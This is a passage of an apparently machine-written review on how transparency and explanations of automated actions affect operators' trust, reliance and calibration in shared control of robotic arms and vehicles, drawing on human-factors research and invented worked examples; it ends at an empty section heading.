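# How transparency and explanation of autonomous actions affect operators' trust in shared control

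## Terms and measures in the study of trust in shared control

In shared control, a person and an automated system act on the same task at the same time, and the machine combines their inputs. Examples include lane-keeping assistance that turns the steering wheel while the driver holds it, and rehabilitation robots that begin a movement and leave the patient to finish it. The operator (the person who shares control with the system or supervises it) often cannot see why the machine acted as it did. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, want to know how this affects the operator's trust and whether an explanation helps.

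A man with little strength in his hands uses a joystick to steer a robotic arm toward a cup. He pushes left, and the arm follows for a moment, then swings right. The device doesn't show why, and the possible causes all look the same from his chair. The software may have detected a glass on the left that he can't see, in which case he should let the arm continue. But it may have picked the bowl next to the cup as his goal, or a sensor may have failed, and in either case he should push back.

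### Shared, traded and supervisory control

The man and the software steer the arm at the same time, which makes this shared control in the strict sense. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, take the distinction between shared and traded control from Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 used "sharing" for a person and a computer working on the same task at the same time, and "trading" for working on it at different times. If the man had pressed a button and let the arm fetch the cup while the joystick lay idle, he and the software would have traded control. In supervisory control, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Traded and supervisory control overlap a good deal, because a person who has handed over a task usually watches the machine do it.

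De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists use "shared control" for almost any setting in which imperfect automation still needs a human. They reserve the term for cases in which a person and automation act together on a task that either could, under the right conditions, also do alone. Warnings and decision aids do not qualify, since they only suggest an action and leave the decision and the movement to the human. The flight computer of a military aircraft with an unstable airframe does not qualify either, because it makes rapid corrections that no pilot could make. A single vehicle can combine shared control with traded control, in which either the human or the automation has control at a given time. For example, a driver who feels guiding forces on the steering wheel while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead shares control of the steering but trades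 control of the speed.

Shared control comes in two main forms. In haptic shared control, the person and the automation both apply force to the same wheel or stick, which remains directly coupled to the vehicle or robot. In input mixing, the software blends the person's command with its own before the machine moves. The difference matters for explanation because a driver with haptic assistance can feel the automation steering in another direction, whereas a joystick with input mixing may move freely, so that the robot's unexpected path is the only sign that the software altered the operator's command.

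Much of the evidence on trust and explanation comes from outside shared control. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 papers and found no field studies among them. Where people and automation cooperated, the automation was mostly a decision aid whose advice the user could follow or reject. Such results apply to shared control by analogy, and the analogy is weakest when the operator has no time to consider advice because a robot arm is already moving.

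### What "transparency" means

"Transparency" has caused at least as much confusion. In *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, Alonso and de la Puente (2018) call it a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings, and they distinguish those meanings.

A system is usually called transparent when its operator can see what it is doing, understand why, and predict what it will do next. A robot can achieve this without words or a screen. Roboticists call a robot's motion legible when an onlooker can tell early where it is heading. For example, an arm reaching for the left-hand cup swings clearly left from the start.

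Other authors treat transparency as a property of the interface and ask what the display offers for an operator to understand. This is convenient for designers, who can build such a property and test for it. Under this definition, a display can be transparent even if the operator doesn't understand it because she has had no training or was looking elsewhere.

Transparency is sometimes used more narrowly to mean explanation in words. Alonso and de la Puente cite Kim and Hinds, who define transparency as the robot offering explanations of its actions. Alonso and de la Puente also cite a list of questions that an explanation interface should be able to answer, from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The user may ask why the system took one action and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

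Transparency also has a separate, mechanical sense. An exoskeleton is mechanically transparent if it follows the wearer's movements without adding resistance that the wearer can feel. A remotely operated arm is mechanically transparent if its operator feels the distant object as though touching it directly. Mechanical transparency does not explain the automation's actions, and it can even interfere with explaining them. In haptic shared control, the driver learns from the force on the wheel that the automation would steer elsewhere, and would not learn this from a wheel that added no force.

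From here on, transparency means how well the operator can tell what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. An explanation is a message, in words, images or touch, that gives the reason for an action. Explanations are one way to provide transparency, and they usually appear in the interface. This report always uses the full term "mechanical transparency" when it means that concept.

Alonso and de la Puente also write that transparency builds trust, which they count among its benefits. But more trust is a benefit only if operators trusted the machine less than was warranted, and is otherwise a hazard.

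### Situation awareness

Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation (level 1), understanding it (level 2) and projecting what comes next (level 3). De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who notices the turned wheel of a sports car, understands that the car might pull out, and expects that she may have to brake. The man with the robotic arm has level 1, since he sees the arm swing right, but he lacks level 2 and can only guess what it will do next. The SAT model of transparency builds on the same levels. Alonso and de la Puente attribute a large share of situation awareness problems to errors of perception (level 1), where the interface never gave the operator the information clearly.

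An operator can also misunderstand the automation while understanding her surroundings. Mode confusion means believing that the system is in one operating mode when it is in another, as when a driver takes her hands off the wheel without realizing that lane-keeping has switched off. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to notice when it fails. Some authors, including Alonso and de la Puente, equate complacency with too much trust, but it is better to distinguish the two, since an exhausted or overloaded operator may stop watching a machine that she does not trust.

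To measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation and ask the operator about it. For the robotic arm, they might ask where the gripper is, why it turned and where it will go next, one question for each level of situation awareness. Researchers cannot freeze real traffic, so outside the simulator they use the Situation-Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which they ask questions while the task continues, or they track the operator's eyes. Freezing the simulation interrupts the task, and questions asked during the task compete with it for the operator's attention. Eye tracking records where the operator looked but not what the operator understood.

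Situation awareness can rise or fall when the machine takes over more of the work. De Winter and colleagues point to experiments in which automated driving improved it in drivers who were motivated to stay attentive. They say these drivers probably had attention to spare because they no longer had to steer.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, acknowledges that trust in automation has no agreed definition. The most useful one for this report comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, who define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Both conditions are necessary, because an operator who knew exactly what a robotic arm would do, or did not care whether it broke a cup, would not need to trust it.

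Reliance is the behaviour of leaving an action to the system or following its advice. In Lee and See's model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than doing the job by hand. Conversely, an operator with too much to do may leave a task to a machine she trusts very little. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it. Sheridan's definition blurs the distinction between trust and reliance because it lets researchers infer trust from use of the automation, as many experimenters do.

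Lee and See treat reliance as a choice to engage or disengage the automation, but acknowledge that this is a simplification because reliance is often a matter of degree. In shared control, reliance is nearly always a matter of degree. The man can let the joystick go slack, hold it lightly or push against the arm as hard as he can.

Sheridan firmly distinguishes the user's trust from the automation's trustworthiness, which people often confuse. The properties he lists as making automation trustworthy include reliability, understandability (whether it reveals how and why it is doing what it is doing) and what he calls explication of intent (whether it communicates what it will do next). He therefore treats transparency as part of what makes a machine worth trusting. This is reasonable but limited, since explaining a bad plan clearly does not make the plan any better.

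Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Some authors prefer the term "undertrust" to "distrust". Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a highly capable system and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution.

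The corresponding failures of behaviour are misuse, which means relying on automation when one should not, and disuse, which means rejecting it when one should rely on it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) popularised the terms. They attributed disuse mostly to false alarms, which teach people to ignore the warnings. They also used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effect on the people left in charge of it. This term is relevant whenever a report blames a failure on an operator's excessive trust, because somebody else decided what the operator could see.

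### Trust questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) introduced the best-known questionnaire, which was meant to rest on data rather than on one theorist's idea of trust. Later papers generally cite the 2000 journal version. To develop the scale, seven graduate students of linguistics or English first picked out the words related to trust from a long list. Then 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or distrust. Other participants rated the similarity of 30 of these words in 435 pairs. The team used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group the words by similarity and wrote one statement for each group.

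The questionnaire has twelve statements, which an operator rates from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system".

Only one of the three groups of participants rated the words with automated systems in mind, while the others thought of trust between people or trust in general. No participant rated a particular system that they had used. Jian and colleagues acknowledged this and called for validation in experiments where a system gets worse and researchers check whether ratings and use fall together. Other people started using the scale without waiting for such validation. Of the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, 16 used it.

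Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) entry later criticized how the scale was constructed. They object that the developers never reported how they turned words into statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements as items. They also suspect that the word groups behind the items match those for trust between people rather than trust in machines. The 1998 report partly supports this suspicion, because the word groups in its list of items follow, word for word, the order of the diagram captioned as human-human trust. But the report's main text attributes some of the same groupings to human-machine trust, so two captions may simply have been swapped.

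Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the scale in its original form tilts answers toward positive ratings. An average above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system, let alone that they trust it too much. It is also unclear whether one score can measure both trust and distrust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it could, because ratings of words for trust and for distrust were almost perfect opposites (correlations around −0.95). But when McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, had people rate particular systems, the statements fell into two groups, with most of the distrust items in one and the trust items in the other. If trust and distrust are separate, an explanation could make an operator less suspicious of a system without making her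 more confident in it, and the average would not show which had changed.

McGrath and colleagues nevertheless favour the scale, with some reason. In two studies of 270 people each, participants read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or another application that performed well or badly, or that served the user's interests or did not. Trust scores differed between the good and bad versions by about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, a very large gap. In the first study, the scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations, and did so better than their general readiness to trust machines. However, participants only read about the systems and said what they would do; they did not operate them.

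### Ratings during the task and records of behaviour

Twelve questions take a while to answer, so experimenters mostly ask them at the end of a session. That is a poor fit for shared control, where a robot arm may swing away once in the middle of a session and otherwise behave sensibly. McGrath and colleagues cut the scale to three items for this reason, and in two further studies the short version predicted people's intentions in much the same way as the long one. Other experimenters use a single question or a button. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Kaniarasu and colleagues in which participants rated their trust in a robot when prompted during the task and pressed buttons whenever their trust changed. The experimenters could then compare these ratings with the robot's reliability at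 that moment. About a third of the studies in the review measured trust only once, and a single rating cannot show whether an explanation steadied an operator's trust after a surprise or only raised it briefly.

Researchers can also measure trust by observing what operators do. Where a system gives advice and the experimenter knows which advice is wrong, the standard measures are how often the operator follows correct recommendations and how often she rejects wrong ones. A related measure, the switch rate, is how often an operator who has first answered alone drops her answer for the system's after seeing its advice. Another approach is to work out the ideal behaviour beforehand. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, described by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could hand images over to an automated aid. The best number to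 hand over depended on the aid's reliability, and handing over 18 images would count as overtrust and 10 as distrust.

Behaviour is an attractive measure of trust because it is what causes accidents. But people also rely on machines for reasons other than trust, and the participants in Jensen's experiment may just have wanted less work. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend using questionnaires and behaviour together, partly because the results can diverge, and report that nearly 20% of the studies they reviewed used both. Behaviour is harder to interpret in continuous shared control because the operator never gives a distinct yes or no, so the experimenter has to decide how hard a push on the stick counts as a rejection.

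### Why a higher trust score does not show better calibration

Nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing what the system can do. Suppose an explanation raises the average trust rating from 4.5 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The explanation may have reduced unwarranted distrust if the system is nearly always right, but it has made people more gullible if the system is right little more than half the time. For this reason, Wischnewski and colleagues excluded from their review any study that only compared trust with and without an explanation.

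Varying a system's reliability helps researchers judge whether operators' trust is warranted, but only partly. Most of the studies in one review checked whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. People can do so and still overtrust both. Some researchers instead correlate trust with reliability, but the correlation can be high even if operators overreact and their trust collapses each time reliability dips slightly. Both methods fall short because trust and reliability are measured in different units. If a system is right 80% of the time and an operator rates their trust in it as 5 out of 7, no one knows whether 5 is the right rating.

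In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) propose a desirable range for trust scores. They surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about biometric payment, using a trust questionnaire, and matched the scores to plain descriptions such as "I mostly trust it". They argue that trust should be moderate to high, and they treat "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. This is a sensible warning against treating the highest score as the goal. But the respondents watched a short video of a system and did not use it in the study, and the researchers set the range by argument, without considering how often either system is right. A range like this can be used to flag a score for a second look, but not to determine whether the score is wrong.

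A hypothetical example shows what the better measures detect and how they can mislead. An operator chooses between two options 100 times, with a recommendation each time. The recommendation is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. Because there are only two options, she chooses correctly whenever she follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. The designers then add an explanation to each recommendation, and she makes 100 similar choices.

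| Invented figures | Correct advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct choices (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 76 (95%) | 14 (70%) | 6 | 82 |
| With explanations | 64 (80%) | 4 (20%) | 16 | 80 |

The operator has become far better at separating good advice from bad. The gap between how often she follows good advice and how often she follows bad advice has grown from 25 to 60 percentage points. Yet her total score has dropped from 82 to 80, which is what she would have scored by following every recommendation.

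This is because she now rejects ten more pieces of wrong advice, but also twelve more pieces of correct advice. Correct advice is four times as common here, so to break even, her rate of following wrong advice would have to fall four points for every point her rate of following correct advice falls. The rate for wrong advice fell 50 points and the rate for correct advice fell 15, a ratio of a little over three to one.

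Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgments, splits the change into how well she tells good advice from bad and how ready she is to say yes. The usual index of the first is d′, the difference between her rates of following good and bad advice after both are converted to units of a normal distribution. With the explanations, it rises from about 1.1 to about 1.7. But she also became too reluctant to say yes, which cancelled the benefit. If she had improved her discrimination but stayed as ready to follow as before, she would still have accepted 76 of the correct items but only about 10 of the wrong ones, and scored about 86.

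A trust questionnaire might well have shown this change as a loss of trust, since she now follows 68 recommendations, down from 90. Because 80 of the recommendations were correct, those totals would suggest that she had gone from overtrust to distrust. That fairly describes her readiness to follow recommendations but leaves out the improvement in her judgment.

The value of the explanations depends on factors outside the operator's mind, such as how often the advice is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the advice were right only half the time, the same rates of following would give the operator about 62 correct choices without explanations and 80 with them. If following wrong advice drives a robotic arm into someone's face, while rejecting correct advice wastes a few seconds, then accepting ten fewer errors outweighs twelve needless refusals.

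## Theories of how unexplained actions lead to overtrust or distrust

Users of a robotic arm can react in opposite ways when it swings away from the cup they were steering toward. One may relax their hold on the joystick, while another pulls it back. Neither knows why the arm moved, so a theory of trust has to explain how the same lack of knowledge can lead to both reactions. Lee and See's 2004 model, built around their definition of trust, is the most influential attempt.

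### From information to reliance

An operator's trust in automation develops in a loop. Information about the automation, mostly from a display but also from training, reputation and gossip, shapes her beliefs about it, and those beliefs shape her trust. Her trust combines with her workload, the risk she perceives and her confidence in her own skill to form her intention to rely on the automation or not, which affects whether she does. What she then sees the automation do gives her new information, which shapes her beliefs again.

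An unexplained action can distort an operator's trust, and the feedback between trust and use can then make the distortion worse. Operators mostly learn to trust a machine by watching it work, so an operator who distrusts it and switches it off no longer sees evidence that could change her mind. Lee and See suspect that this is one reason trust does not fully recover when an unreliable machine improves. An operator who trusts the machine a great deal may check it less often, miss its occasional faults and trust it even more. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up far apart, one leaving everything to the automation and the other doing everything by hand.

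Lee and See did not work out how shared control changes this loop. The man with the robotic arm keeps hold of the joystick, so he never stops getting evidence about the software. But with input mixing he sees only the combined movement, so he may not be able to tell whether a smooth or clumsy reach was due to his own steering or to the software.

People also turn information into trust in different ways. They may reason about how the machine works or judge it by its category, such as by trusting a device because it came from a hospital. They also react emotionally when it meets or violates their expectations. Lee and See give emotion the most weight because they think it influences reasoning more than reasoning influences it. If they are right, a sudden tug on the joystick lowers trust before the user has thought about it, and a later explanation has to counter that feeling.

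Lee and See note that automation can lose operators' trust even when it performs well, if it does not do what they expect. For example, when a robotic arm swerves to avoid knocking over a glass, a user who did not see the glass knows only that the arm disobeyed him. Lee and See also cite experiments from 1996 and 2000 in which a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large but constant one. Operators will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. People can learn to predict a fault without knowing its cause, but an explanation is often the quickest way to learn the pattern.

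### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that people base their trust on into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

When the arm swings right without explanation, its user knows something about its performance because he saw the movement. He also knows its general purpose, which is to help him pick things up. But he doesn't know the process, meaning the sensor reading or rule that turned the arm, so he has to guess it. Lee and See say that people do infer one basis of trust from another. A user who thinks "it has worked all week, so it must have seen something" infers a sound process from a good record and may overtrust the arm, while one who thinks "it is going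 for the bowl" infers a bad process from one odd movement and may distrust it.

Watching a robot more closely does not always reveal why it is acting as it is. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that a robot may hesitate because it is being cautious, yielding, replanning or failing. A person should wait in some of these cases and intervene in others. They would like robots to explain themselves mainly through motion, with lights or messages only where the motion remains ambiguous.

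But making motion more legible can make it less predictable to someone who already knows the goal. For example, a robot arm that exaggerates its swing toward a cup takes a less expected route. A designer therefore has to know whether the user is more likely to be unsure of the goal or of the path.

When operators don't know how a machine chooses its actions, their trust in it is also fragile. According to Lee and See, trust can be quite stable when it has several bases but volatile when it has only one. An operator who knows only the machine's past performance has no other reason to keep trusting it after a failure, and no way to judge whether the failure was a fluke.

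Much of this goes back to the psychologist Bonnie Muir, who proposed a model of trust between people and machines in 1987 and developed it in 1994. Lee and See credit her with an early account of calibration. She borrowed from research on close relationships, in which trust is based first on a partner's predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. The three stages correspond roughly to performance, process and purpose.

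In 1996, Muir and Moray used a simulated pasteurizer to test the idea that faith is the last stage of operators' trust in automation to develop. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a later study that returned to the same task, notes that their results suggested the opposite order, with faith first. Lee and See offer a plausible explanation, that the bases of trust are kinds of information and people use whichever they have. The operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it do anything, so their trust began as faith. A new user of a robotic arm is in much the same position, because he knows what the arm is for but has barely seen it work and doesn't know how it works. An unexplained swing in the first week therefore tests his trust when he has little experience or understanding of the arm to support it.

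### Trust that is right on average and wrong at the moment

An operator whose trust matches a machine's average capability can still misjudge when to rely on it. Lee and See therefore consider what the operator trusts and when that trust changes, as well as its resolution.

With high functional specificity, an operator trusts each part of the machine according to what that part can do. She may trust the gripper but not the obstacle detector. People can do this. In the process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But the operator has to know which part acted. If the obstacle detector made the arm turn and the device doesn't show this, she can only blame the arm as a whole for the movement.

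When trust has high temporal specificity, it follows the machine's capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by the surroundings. For example, an operator trusts a camera less in fog, when it works worse, and more when the fog clears. When temporal specificity is low, her trust lags behind. It may stay high after fog has blocked the camera's view and drop only after the failure, perhaps just as the fog lifts.

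### The operator who is out of the loop

Other researchers start from situation awareness, or what the operator knows, and treat trust as one of its consequences. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the result and take over when it fails. This job is hard to do well because people gain much of their understanding of a process by controlling it. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so that everything looks normal until the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways.

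Donald Norman (1990), in *The 'problem' with automation*, argued that the problem was poor feedback rather than automation itself. He pointed out that a human co-pilot who had to correct the aircraft's course more and more would probably mention it, while an autopilot makes the same corrections silently. Silent correction can encourage overtrust at first, because the machine appears faultless while the corrections work, and then distrust, because it appears to fail without warning. In shared control of a robotic arm, the software might silently compensate for a weakening motor, and the user would notice only when the arm dropped a cup.

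Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave three reasons why operators who are out of the loop in this way are slow to notice a problem and take over. Monitoring dulls their vigilance, they process information passively because they are not acting on it, and automation often removes or changes the feedback they used to get. An explanation directly supplies only the missing feedback, so it may do little for an operator who has stopped paying attention.

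Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory turned Endsley's levels into a specification for displays. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the SAT model, which lists what an operator needs to know about an intelligent agent such as a robot:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the action it proposes.
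- Level 2 covers its reasoning, and the constraints that it took into account when planning.
- Level 3 covers what it projects will happen, including the likelihood of success or failure and the uncertainty of the projection.

For the robotic arm, level 1 might be a light on the object the arm is heading for. Level 2 might be an outline around the glass it is avoiding, and level 3 a faint line that shows its path and turns red if the arm is likely to miss. In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues say that levels of transparency don't have to. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome.

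Chen and colleagues also drew on Lee and See's three bases of trust, but they used "purpose" differently. Lee and See define purpose as the designers' intent. Chen and colleagues' example is an unmanned vehicle's current purpose, such as looking for threats along a route, which is closer to its immediate goal. The difference matters here because the man using the arm knows why the designers built it but not which object is its target.

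Chen and colleagues write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". A display that reveals an unreliable machine should make people trust it less. The researchers do expect better decisions, with less misuse and disuse. They also list an outcome in which the operator rightly overrides the automation but makes a different mistake. For example, a man who correctly realises that the arm is heading for the wrong object may still push it into a glass that he can't see. His level of trust is appropriate, but he lacks information about the surroundings. Experimenters have since tested the SAT levels on operators who supervise robots, and the results do not always fit the model.

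### Shared awareness and shared intent

In *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013), Joseph Lyons, a US Air Force psychologist, groups what a person needs to know about a robot into several models. The intentional model covers what the robot is for and how it will generally treat people, including whether it might override them. The task model covers its current goal, progress, abilities and errors. The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions, and the environment model covers what it knows about terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

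His examples show how the right information changes the way an operator interprets a robot's action. In one, a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense to an operator who knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but an operator who knows that it is supposed to be flying back to base will suspect a fault. In another example, the robot reports that its sensors detect signs of life less reliably in mountains. The operator can then send people instead, use another machine, or let the robot continue while expecting less of it.

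Lyons also wanted the robot to show its information about the human, including who is responsible for which task and whether the person seems tired or overloaded. This is especially relevant to shared control, because the user could tell the arm's errors from his own if the arm indicated how much of the movement it had contributed.

Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, describe the aim of transparency as shared awareness and shared intent between person and machine. Shared awareness concerns the task, the surroundings and the division of labour, while shared intent concerns why the machine acts as it does. In their example, a rescue robot leaves its planned route to look for survivors, and operators who do not understand why may override it. Less convincingly, they suggest that a robot could describe its recommendation as in the user's "best interests" so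 that people perceive it as benevolent. A robot can say this about good and bad recommendations alike, so the phrase would raise trust without helping anyone to calibrate it.

### Trust in the machine and trust in oneself

An operator's trust in a machine isn't enough to predict whether she will use it, because she also considers doing the task herself. In the early 2000s, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people compare how reliable an automated aid seems with how reliable they think they are, and tested this framework in experiments. In their framework, a person who trusts a machine moderately will use it if she trusts herself less and otherwise ignore it. She may misjudge the machine's reliability or her own. The framework also allows for motives other than accuracy, such as saving effort.

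Lee and See give self-confidence a similar role and cite some evidence for it. Errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew, where they were confident, than in one they did not know. In a 1993 study, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that experimenters had based on the participants' own behaviour, so that it performed exactly as well as they did.

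An invented example shows how this comparison can lead operators who lack the same information to make opposite errors. A robot picks up and moves objects, and an operator either leaves each task to the robot or does it by remote control. (In shared control she would vary how firmly she steers, but all-or-nothing choices keep the arithmetic simple.) Of every 100 tasks, 80 are in open space, where the robot succeeds 95% of the time, and 20 are near glass, where it succeeds only 60% of the time, so its overall success rate is 88%. One operator succeeds 85% of the time by remote control and another 90%, with or without glass nearby.

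| Invented successes per 100 tasks | Open space (80 tasks) | Near glass (20 tasks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does everything | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| First operator does everything by hand | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| First operator, told which condition holds | 76 (robot) | 17 (by hand) | 93 |
| Second operator does everything by hand | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Second operator, told which condition holds | 76 (robot) | 18 (by hand) | 94 |

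Suppose both operators know the robot's overall success rate is 88% but not that it does worse near glass. The first operator succeeds 85% of the time by hand, so she always relies on the robot. This is misuse near glass, where she would do much better herself. The second operator succeeds 90% of the time by hand, so he never relies on the robot. This is disuse in open space, where the robot would do better than he does. Once the robot signals whether it is in open space or near glass, both operators use it in open space and take over near glass. She gains five successes per 100 tasks, and he gains four.

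Both operators knew the robot's average performance exactly and made the best choice they could with that knowledge, so neither was gullible or stubborn. Their trust was well calibrated in the ordinary sense, but it lacked temporal specificity, meaning that it did not change as the robot's performance changed.

The signal's benefit depends on the operator's skill. It doesn't help someone who succeeds less than 60% of the time by hand, who should always use the robot, or someone who succeeds more than 95% of the time, who should never use it. It helps most when the operator succeeds 88% of the time, which is also the robot's average, and then it adds 5.6 successes per 100 tasks. An experimenter who tests an explanation only on people far better or far worse than the robot may wrongly conclude that the explanation is useless.

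### Why an explanation may not help

The example assumes that the signal adds no work for the operator, but real explanations do. Chen and colleagues accept that workload should rise with the amount of information on the display, because the operator has more to read and process. If watching the signal made the first operator fail at five more tasks in every 100, she would lose everything she had gained from it. Lyons and Havig add that irrelevant or excessive information can leave people more uncertain than before. The usual remedy is to let the software do the calculation and show the result simply. In this case, a light on the joystick that comes on near glass would be enough, without an explanation of the sensor physics.

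However, a machine can't explain limits that it fails to detect. The light only works if the robot can detect glass, and poor detection of glass may be the reason it fails there. Suppose it detects glass half the time. The first operator would take over in 10 of the 20 glass tasks and leave the other 10 to the robot, for a total of 90.5 successes, whereas she had 93 with a perfect signal. The second operator would get 91, only one more than the 90 he gets by ignoring the robot altogether.

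Another objection is that people may understand an explanation and still act as they did before. Lee and See's model allows for this, since trust is only one influence on reliance. The man may understand that the arm is wrong but lack the strength to stop it. Or he may believe that the arm is better than he is near the edge of the table but still prefer to steer because he enjoys it. Better understanding makes better reliance possible, but experiments need to test whether reliance actually improves.

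Some operators may also be right to check a machine only rarely. Lee and See mention Neville Moray's argument that this can be the best policy, because checking takes effort and failures are rare. On this view, an operator who misses a failure after months of reliable operation has not necessarily overtrusted the machine, and more explanations might just waste her time. This seems right when failures do little harm, but it is a poor argument for rarely checking a robot that feeds people.

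Finally, the way an explanation is presented may change trust regardless of what the machine can do. Lee and See report that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. Concrete, realistic displays tend to increase trust in general. They therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better if people can understand it well enough to know when to use it.

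### What computer models of trust can show

Some researchers have turned these theories into equations or simulations. In 1994, Lee and Moray modeled trust as a quantity that changes gradually in response to the machine's performance. In the simplest equation of this type, dT/dt = (P − T)/τ, trust T moves toward the level P that current performance warrants, and the time constant τ determines how quickly. If τ is several minutes and the robot spends ten seconds near glass, trust hardly changes before the danger has passed. Lee and See report that the time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. However, the model describes how trust follows performance and does not represent how people interpret an explanation.

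Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, modelled trust as a product of ordinary memory. They started with data from people searching aerial images for a target. On each trial, participants chose between an automated assistant, which gave an immediate hint but was right only 70% of the time, and a commander, who was always right but took five seconds. Cues on the screen, such as the number of sensors and the age of the data, helped participants judge the assistant.

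The model stores each experience as a set of cues, a choice and an outcome. For a new choice, it retrieves similar experiences, weights recent and frequent ones more heavily, and selects the option with the best expected outcome. The activation of a memory depends on the sum of t^(−d) over all past encounters, where t is the time since each encounter and d is the decay rate. With d at 0.5, a common setting, one encounter a minute ago counts as much as ten encounters 100 minutes ago. This would explain why a single recent surprise can outweigh a long record of good experiences.

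It also gives a possible mechanism for the glass example. Without a cue for glass, the model would blend its memories of good and bad attempts into one average. With the cue, it would retrieve mainly the attempts made near glass. Lebiere and colleagues found that the model's internal estimate of the assistant's reliability was comparable to people's ratings. They then simulated what would happen if an adversary removed the cues or made them misleading, but they present such simulations as a low-effort way to find hypotheses for later studies with people. The model matched people who had the cues, which is some reason to take its predictions seriously but does not show how people would behave if the cues disappeared.

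The results of *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) call for more caution. Kalluri simulated teams of people and robots and compared the results with a meta-analysis of studies on trust in robots. The correlations between trust and its causes fell within the published confidence intervals for four of eight factors. Transparency was one of the four, with a simulated correlation of 0.38 against a benchmark of 0.45. But that benchmark is for robot attributes in general, and Kalluri used the same figure for warmth and communication. He also set some of the model's parameters from that meta-analysis, so the comparison is not fully independent.

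The most striking result is that simulated people ended up trusting unreliable robots more than reliable and transparent ones. Average final trust was 73 out of 100 with the unreliable robots, although only 33% of tasks succeeded, and 38 with the reliable ones, although 64% succeeded. Kalluri interprets this as overtrust in the first group and undertrust in the second. However, most of the difference came from the starting values, which he had set at 70 for the first group and 20 for the second. Trust rose, as one would hope, by more with the reliable robots (about 18 points) than with the unreliable ones (about 3).

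Kalluri also suggests that transparency let the second group work well without much trust. But he had also raised the robots' reliability to 90% in that scenario. When he varied one factor at a time, reliability accounted for 93% of the variance in task success and transparency for 3%. In this model, transparency is a number from 0 to 100 that affects how trust responds to what the robots do. No simulated robot gives a reason for an action and no simulated person misunderstands one, so the results don't show whether a good explanation works better than a misleading one.

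## Experiments with automated advice and monitoring

People misread explanations, ignore them and sometimes believe them too readily. Researchers have studied this mostly with automated advice, because mistakes are easy to count in that setting. In other experiments, participants mainly watch the automation work. Neither setting involves shared control, so the results apply to the robotic arm only by analogy.

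### The hidden soldier

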